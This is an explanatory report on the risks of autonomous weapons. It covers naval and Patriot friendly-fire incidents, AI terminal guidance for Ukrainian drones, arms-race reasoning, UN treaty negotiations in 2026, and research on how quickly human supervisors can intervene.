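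The Stark's crew had more warning than this suggests. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says an officer noticed the aircraft change course at 9.07 p.m., and nobody could find the captain. At 9.09 a lookout reported an incoming missile, but no one told the officer who needed to know. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported that investigators also suspected the gun was faulty, since it should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode. According to the same newspaper's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the Navy's investigation blamed the ship's command and concluded that the crew could have defended the ship with the equipment it had.

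People who want faster weapons can reply that a working gun in automatic mode could have fired without anyone having to find the captain. But Brindel had a sound reason for keeping it in manual, since in automatic it could have shot down a harmless aircraft, the kind of unintended engagement that worries Scharre.

### How far the ship case stretches

Few critics dispute the ship case, and ARI exempts time-critical defences from its five-second rule. What critics object to is using that case to justify weapons that search for targets. Very few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, and a defensive gun's crew is on board and can cut its power. A drone looking for vehicles over land has to distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's, often with nobody nearby to shut it off.

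Time also matters less on land. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months in a Ukrainian team flying small attack drones, which pilots steer using video goggles. In the best conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from request to impact. Removing a five-second approval would shorten that by about half of one per cent.

Even at sea, time is short partly because of where the radar is. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile 235 km away. If the aircraft is near the ship, the crew would have more than four and a half minutes' warning of the faster missile. A navy that can afford such aircraft can give its officers more time, though an enemy may shoot the aircraft down first.

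Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, extends the ship case to a hypothetical Chinese hypersonic missile attack that leaves 90 seconds to respond. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he considers an automatic response low-risk because it happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

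Defending a base is much like defending a ship. Defending against a hypersonic missile is harder, because an interceptor that acts within 90 seconds of launch has to distinguish an attack from a test or a satellite launch. The interceptor may endanger few bystanders, but a mistaken interception could look like an act of war.

Michael told these stories to explain a quarrel with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, which Michael rejected because nobody could list every use the military might need over twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account and argues that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for such weapons. The scenarios are good arguments for the exceptions Anthropic reportedly offered, but much weaker arguments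 for a general permission, which would also cover weapons with more time to act and harder targets.

### Drones that lose their pilots

A drone flown by radio needs its pilot until impact, so an enemy can defeat it with a jammer beside the target. By Jajcay's count, 43% of the sorties the team flew hit their target, while enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jamming brought down about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. If the drones lost to jamming and interference had instead done as well as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 68%.

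Automatic terminal guidance, software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked, is meant to close that gap. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why this works against the small jammers that protect individual vehicles. These jammers reach only 200 to 300 metres, and the software can lock on from about a kilometre away, so the drone can cross the jammed area without its pilot. The software also avoids the two- to three-second radio delay that makes moving vehicles hard to hit by hand.

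| Drones | Hit rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most manually flown drones | 10–15% | CSIS interviews with front-line operators |
| Manually flown, skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS interviews with front-line operators |
| Manually flown, one team | 43% | Jajcay's own count |
| With automatic terminal guidance | 70–80% | CSIS interviews with soldiers and manufacturers |

A unit needs eight drones on average for each hit at a hit rate of 12.5%, but only one or two at 75%. Jajcay estimates that a sortie costs about $500, and CSIS describes a guidance module that costs $50 to $100, so the module would cut the cost of a hit from about $4,000 to $800. Soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, while the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks. These savings in money and training time matter a great deal to commanders facing a much larger army, who told CSIS that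 they aim to get soldiers out of direct combat altogether.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the people who gave CSIS the highest figures make or sell the equipment. Guided drones would hit less than twice as often as Jajcay's team did, whereas CSIS reports a three- to fourfold increase. Jajcay also blames some of the jamming losses on commanders who insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on.

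Pilots nevertheless believe in AI guidance. One with the call sign Mex said that a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without it, according to Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. The technology has spread quickly since then. A defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 mid-range Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

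In late 2024 the share of Russian long-range drones and decoys that Ukraine reported as lost to electronic interference rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. A Ukrainian adviser says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that two zones of jamming over Kyiv now stop drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio, while autonomous ones still hit the city. But autonomy doesn't protect a drone from guns and missiles. Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 long-range drones for about ten to get through Russian air defences, according to Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025).

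### Homing and choosing

Nearly all of this evidence concerns drones that home in on a target after a person has chosen it. It therefore strongly supports semi-autonomous drones but has little bearing on drones that search for targets themselves. The figures also record hits but not mistakes. If the pilot marks the wrong vehicle, a guided drone is more likely than an unguided one to destroy it.

Software that homes in on targets is starting to choose them too. Mex's guidance software can recognise cars and motorcycles, and can move the pilot's marker onto a car by itself. Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones whose software identifies military equipment in the video during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). If a pilot marks a treeline and the software finds a vehicle in it, the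 software has chosen the target within the area the pilot marked.

A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video without any radio signal. Such drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). They weaken the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary, because the pilot can watch and steer the drone throughout its flight.

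But the cable can snag on trees, and the drone can't safely circle or double back. Jajcay reports that 10 km of cable roughly doubled the drone's price. The Kyiv Independent reports that cable prices have since risen sharply, hampering Russia's drone units. Cable suits short flights along the front much better than strikes hundreds of kilometres away, so the case for autonomy is stronger for long-range drones.

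### The comparison with real soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons need only behave better than soldiers do to be worth using. As Horowitz summarises the argument, soldiers kill people unnecessarily out of rage, revenge or exhaustion, while a machine doesn't tire and presumably doesn't feel anything. Arkin adds that a robot has no need to protect itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint who fear a bomb may fire at a car that fails to slow down, while a robot could wait and risk being blown up.

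In July 1988, the year after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing. In his review of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman listed the loss of life on the Stark among the events that formed the background. People made both errors, failing to fire at incoming missiles on the Stark and firing at an airliner on the Vincennes.

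Horowitz gives the usual reply that a soldier may spare an enemy who is putting down a weapon or seems about to surrender, while a robot would carry out its orders. A robot also follows its programming when the programming is wrong. Horowitz thinks the danger grows the more a machine has to discriminate between targets, so he worries much less about a munition that attacks a type of radar than about a drone patrolling for insurgents. Arkin's argument is weakest for weapons like the drone, although angry or frightened soldiers do much of their harm in that kind of fighting.

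Arkin compares a well-designed machine with soldiers at their worst, so his comparison is unfair in the opposite direction from Scharre's. Settling the matter would require counting wrong attacks by machines and soldiers in similar conditions. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that such evidence was hard to gather because the weapons mostly didn't exist yet.

Much of the benefit Arkin describes doesn't require a machine that can fire on its own. Suppose a weapon fires only if the soldier and the software both accept the target. The software could then block a revenge killing, and the soldier could refuse to shoot at a school bus that the software had labelled a troop carrier. The weapon would also fail to fire at some genuine targets and would be slower. The delay might be fatal for a ship under attack, but it usually wouldn't be at a checkpoint.

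### Rivals who may not wait

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, argued in August 2016 that other countries would build such weapons and that the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it held back. "They are not going to be as constrained as we are," he said. In July 2017, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, said he expected a "raucous debate" over whether to take people out of lethal decisions, but he wanted to keep the restriction against doing so. Scharre quotes both in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*.

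Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, holds that advantage goes to the side that can process information, command its forces and strike faster and on a larger scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that software can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation almost to nothing, but the whole process still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. On this argument, a rival that lets the machine decide would be faster by orders of magnitude.

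The contributor starts with computer security. According to one industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Defenders who wait for someone to review each repair may lose to attackers who act without waiting. This is good evidence about networks but weaker evidence about weapons, because a bad repair is often easier to undo than a mistaken strike.

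The Pentagon is acting on the argument. It asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 financial year, up from $225 million the year before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Michael told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These plans cover many kinds of uncrewed systems, including ones with a person in control, so they are clearer evidence of a race to build drones than of a race to remove people from decisions.

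A race can leave both sides worse off even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose an army that switches to unsupervised weapons loses 1 point to accidents. If its rival waits, the army also gains 3 points and the rival loses 3. If both switch, neither gains an advantage, so each ends up 1 point worse off than if both had waited.

| | Rival waits for people | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Army waits for people** | 0 | −3 |
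| **Army switches** | 2 | −1 |

Whatever its rival does, the army does better by switching, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore end up with −1, when each would have had 0 if both had waited. Kendall's argument is correct for each country on its own, which is also why both might want an agreement.

This result depends on accidents doing little harm. If they lower the army's score by more than 3 points, the army does better to wait, even against a rival that has switched. Mistaken clashes between the two sides' machines would add to the harm, and so would an enemy who learned to deceive or break into the weapons. The argument from competition therefore depends on an estimate of the risks of hacking and malfunction.

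### What supporters concede

Few people who hold this view think the risk of autonomy is small. CSIS's study is enthusiastic about AI guidance but calls full autonomy "high risk" unless operators can understand how the software makes decisions. Ukraine says that a person must make every decision to strike, but its engineers have automated much of the rest. In a combat trial, an interceptor drone did 95% of the work of shooting down a Russian attack drone, from launch to destruction, and the operator had to click only once, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*.

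Of those who hold this view, The Cipher Brief's contributor concedes the most, accepting that nobody yet has the evidence needed to trust most of the autonomous systems militaries are considering, and that a mistaken strike can't be reversed. The contributor still thinks token approval is worse than either real review or none, because it slows the weapon down without making it safer. On this view, a military should either give the reviewer enough time and a narrow enough task to make a real judgement, or admit that the weapon is autonomous and design its safeguards on that basis.

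## The view that only binding international limits will contain the risk

If two armies each gain by switching to unsupervised weapons, but both are worse off once both have switched, they have a reason to make an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants governments to make such an agreement binding. So do Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, and most of the governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They argue that some weapons behave in ways their users can't foresee or stop, and that no country will give up such weapons alone. Many of them also think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill anybody, but their argument about operational risk doesn't depend on that belief.

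### Why promises may not hold

In the invented example of the two armies, each army gained 2 points by switching, whatever its rival did. A treaty can cancel that gain if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 2 points, perhaps through sanctions or lost allies, but a pledge with no penalty leaves the scores unchanged.

For a penalty to deter cheating, an army must also think it could get caught. If it thinks the chance of being caught is one in four, it still gains on average from cheating unless the penalty exceeds 8 points. A treaty that is hard to check therefore needs very heavy penalties.

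There is some evidence that voluntary restraint is weakening. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a non-binding blueprint on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next agreement, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. CIGI expects accidents and miscalculations to feed an escalating spiral if states have no shared limits. But the fall in signatures also suggests that a treaty would struggle to win support, since a government that won't sign a voluntary text is unlikely to sign a binding one.

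Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users need a working understanding of a weapon before they can control it, and it therefore supports rules on clear displays, guidance and training. Scharre similarly wants operators to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour and correct it. The disagreement is over who decides when the risk is acceptable. Scharre leaves that to each military. Austria told a meeting in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another reason not to leave the decision to one military is that its accidents can kill passengers on a foreign airliner or draw a neighbouring country into a war, though the people affected had no say in the risk.

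The case for binding limits is weakest for armed groups. They can't join a treaty, and they could build a crude autonomous drone themselves, because the software can be fairly simple. A drone that works reliably under heavy jamming is harder to build, so a group would more likely buy, steal or capture one. Smaller arsenals and rules on sales would make that less likely.

### What the rules would require

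The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has spent three years on a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Its main provisions address some of the three conditions that make these weapons risky more fully than others.

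| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Condition it mainly addresses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons whose effects can't be anticipated and limited | Openness to attack, by implication | Could exclude a weapon that an enemy can easily misdirect |
| Limits on duration and number of engagements | Speed | Caps the wrong attacks however fast the weapon fires |
| Limits on types of target and area | Little supervision | Keeps an unwatched weapon away from places where it might misjudge |
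| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Little supervision | Ends a failure that would otherwise continue |
| No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself | Little supervision | Stops a learning system from drifting away from its orders |
| Training, and measures against automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) | Little supervision | Makes a human check more than a formality |

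A limit on the number of engagements works even when a supervisor is too slow to intervene. The faster of the two hypothetical weapons could fire all 12 of its missiles before anyone halted it. If it had to stop after three engagements and wait for new orders, it would make only three wrong attacks. But fifty such weapons could still make 150, so the limit would have to cover the whole operation. The draft leaves it unclear whether states would count engagements by weapon or by operation.

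The draft sets no numerical limits on operating time, area or number of engagements. It also doesn't require that a person be able to halt the weapon. Under the draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a drone without an abort link could comply by carrying a timer that disables it.

The drones reportedly tested near Bakhmut would have met some of these conditions. They flew to a set area, and the manufacturer could presumably have fitted timers. However, the draft also says states "should" restrict such weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would rule out targeting soldiers. This wording is weaker than that of the draft's outright bans. Stop Killer Robots wants an explicit prohibition on weapons that target people.

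### How hacking entered the talks

In 2016 the CCW's members noted that the "risks posed by cyber operations" to these weapons needed more consideration, according to Vignard's 2017 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. At the time, governments were discussing cyber operations in a separate UN group, usually through different officials, and Vignard found almost no contact between the two sets of talks.

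In 2019, the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring new weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining the weapons. A state could comply by considering these matters without acting on them. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain*, a Leiden University thesis by van de Pol (2021), recommends common security standards and a way to ensure that states meet them, because competition might otherwise push states to field insecure weapons.

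The December 2025 draft has no provision on hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. It would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, but that provision concerns changes "by the system" and doesn't mention an intruder who changes the target list. The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects might be more useful. If a commander knows the enemy is spoofing satellite signals along the front, it is hard to claim that anyone can anticipate where a drone steering by those signals will strike. A lawyer could derive a security requirement from this ban, though a government that disliked it could dispute the reading.

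At UN talks on autonomous weapons in January 2026, some participants wanted predictability, reliability and traceability restored to the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks. By September the draft required autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The United States and Russia had those words removed on the final day, along with a requirement that people review targets identified by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Human Rights Watch said the final text also dropped references to explainability and traceability. The final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law.

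These deletions matter for security even though none of the deleted words refers to hacking. A weapon that someone can send to the wrong village with a cheap transmitter isn't reliable, so a rule on reliability would have been a natural basis for a security standard. Traceability helps investigators work out whether a bad strike came from a bug or an intrusion.

The provisions on proliferation were also cut back. The December draft told states not to make or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully. In September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, probably this one, because some delegations thought the word "shall" sounded too much like a treaty. Armenia then regretted that the revised text didn't address the transfer of these weapons or their diversion to unauthorized users (transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

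### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. In one week in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. The second count is looser because it includes states that were only open to negotiating, which commits them to very little. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty.

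Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the CCW committee, suggested finishing in 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. At the September meeting, Britain and China had both asked for a new mandate with broad support but had not called for a treaty.

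*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a week of talks that began with Russia blocking the agenda. A clear majority of states at first backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

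The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the group has finished drafting. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Two days before the meeting ended, the ICRC had warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

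Thöni's claim has some merit. The group's previous task, as set out by the United Nations (2025), was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and it must now write the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this in 1997 with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might change what most armies buy but have little effect on the countries competing hardest to develop them. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, judges that military advantage and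 great-power status appear to come first, which suggests that the great powers would not join such a treaty.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The case against further restrictions has some force, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions to protect civilians, and much of the draft repeats it. Even the draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects includes the words "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war).

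Most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. For operational risk, the main gap is that the law largely judges commanders' decisions by the information they had. If an enemy spoofs a drone into attacking a village, the drone's commander may have broken no rule if the precautions were reasonable. Limiting the drone to half an hour and two attacks would reduce the harm whether or not anyone was to blame.

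The expert group has adopted a working definition by consensus, which weakens another long-standing objection from opponents, that states can't regulate what they can't define. Eleven months earlier, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had counted the definition among the main disagreements and thought the group might never settle them. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished weapons used against a particular formation chosen by the attackers from weapons that choose their own targets within a class. The Pentagon draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

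This answers much, but perhaps not all, of the objection. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions whether the consensus is real. Turkey accepted the definition only as a description that states may revise, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

### Checking limits that exist only in software

A limit on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for human approval. An army could show inspectors the version that waits, then load the other before a battle. Even if inspectors read the source code, they would still have to confirm that the same code runs on every drone and stays there after each update. Recognition software is even harder to check because it depends on millions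 of learned numbers, and inspectors can tell little from them about how it will respond to an unfamiliar image.

Many governments would refuse such an inspection anyway. Turkey put on record that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. Commercial secrecy is one motive, but there is also a sound military one. If an enemy obtained the code that inspectors use to check a weapon's limits, it could search that code for flaws, so thorough verification could make the weapon easier to hack.

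Defining weapons by capability helps a little, because a ship's gun with an automatic mode then falls under the rules even if its crew says they never use that mode. But a software update can add the capability to a drone after inspectors have checked it.

Supporters can reply that much of the law of war works without inspections. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, for example, has none. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons also lacked inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. Once a war has begun, an army can take apart the enemy drones it recovers, which could make violations easier to detect, though a drone that explodes on impact may leave little to examine.

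States could also build some of the limits into hardware, such as a small magazine, a short-lived battery or a self-destruct timer with its own circuit. Inspectors can check these parts, and an intruder can't enlarge a magazine over a radio link. Hardware would limit how long the weapon operates and how many attacks it makes, but limits on what it attacks would still depend on software that can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

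## Can a supervisor step in before harm is done?

The arguments over human control, speed and treaties all depend partly on how well people can supervise machines. Researchers have studied this in laboratories, and air-defence crews have worked with highly automated weapons since the 1980s.

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to notice that something is odd, understand what it is, decide to intervene, and press a button or give an order. The command then has to take effect. Suppose a supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice a problem, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide and 2 to act, and a radio link adds 3 more. The weapon will have been failing for 25 seconds by the time the command takes effect. A clearer display might shorten that more than a better button would, because noticing and understanding the problem take 15 of those seconds and acting takes only 2.

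### How long people take

The most precise timings come from research on drivers. Marc Green, a psychologist, reviewed studies of braking in 2000 and concluded that drivers who expect a signal can reach the brake pedal in about 0.7 seconds. They take about 1.5 seconds if something surprises them, such as a car pulling out of a side road. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues compared 129 studies in which drivers had to take back control of an automated car. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average, and longer if they had been holding a phone or tablet.

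These times measure how quickly a driver acts, and a driver who has grabbed the wheel may not yet know where the other cars are. Understanding can take far longer when the problem is unfamiliar, as it did at Three Mile Island. A weapon's operator probably falls somewhere between the driver and the reactor operators, because the choice is usually simple (fire or don't) but the reason not to fire may be hard to see.

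Supervisors must notice an error before they can stop it, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, quotes an American general who described the air-defence operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator may serve for years without seeing a friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as a missile.

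Having other tasks also makes it harder for a supervisor to notice faults. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the missed faults when the system's reliability had varied, but about a third when it had been constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of them. So people can supervise a machine well, but they tend to miss its failures when its reliability has been constant and they have other work to do.

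One person may also have to supervise several weapons. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, warn that dividing attention among several tasks can limit what a networked force achieves. In a hypothetical case, if six drones request approval at once and each decision takes 15 seconds, the operator doesn't start on the last request for 75 seconds. Either that drone waits, and perhaps loses its target, or the operator rushes all six decisions.

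### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

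Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards an airbase in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

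US Central Command blamed the mistake on the aircraft's failed IFF equipment, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit didn't show, but it also found several problems on the ground. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered so many of the kinds available around the world that they also matched a Tornado coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

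The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. A minute would have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery whether anyone was expecting friendly aircraft, while ten seconds would have allowed little more than reading the symbol and deciding whether to believe it. The board also found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which discouraged waiting.

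After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check before each shot. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in early April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, the third airman to die in the two incidents.

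Formally, the computer could not launch without a person's action, but the officer either hadn't known or had forgotten that the order to get ready would fire the missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and doubts that the crew ever knew there was an aircraft in front of them.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing the military's findings, reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If the same interference affected what all three groups saw, their agreement was little better as evidence than one group's judgement.

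### Few missiles among many aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. Over 30 days, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

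A ratio like that makes supervision necessary even with good software. If the computer recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, there would be 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of all alarms would be wrong. An operator told only that the software was 99.9% accurate would not know that most of its alarms were false.

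The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force moved the human check from Patriot crews, who had too little information, to its own commanders. It forbade crews to fire without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. Hawley says this in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can grant permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

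### Why the crews trusted the machine

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, led the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootings. In 2004 his team read the official inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Its explanation starts with the Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, an older system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit there, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can also hit airliners and friendly jets.

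Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training did not cover this. After the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

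Hawley argues that by 2003 the crews were doing what the Army had taught them. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon's rules required "positive human control", but in his experience this often meant little more than having somebody sit at the console.

Hawley had warned the Army about this in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the shootings were predictable. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, also criticised the training and the trust in automation. More troublingly, Hawley later reported that simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still far too frequent in 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command team meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still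 occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Like Scharre, Hawley accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of missiles. He wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the system, but this takes longer than armies usually allow. He has also come to doubt that any amount of training can make people reliable at monitoring such systems.

### When people misread good data

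The USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, is the standard contrasting example, because its equipment was mostly right. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew came to believe it was an attacking F-14 fighter and mistook its climb for a descent. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing that the aircraft was a possible threat, much longer than the Patriot crew's minute or ten seconds.

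More time did not help, because the crew used it to collect evidence for what they already believed. A computer that compared the aircraft's successive altitudes would have detected that it was climbing. This is a good argument for having machines check people, and not only the other way around.

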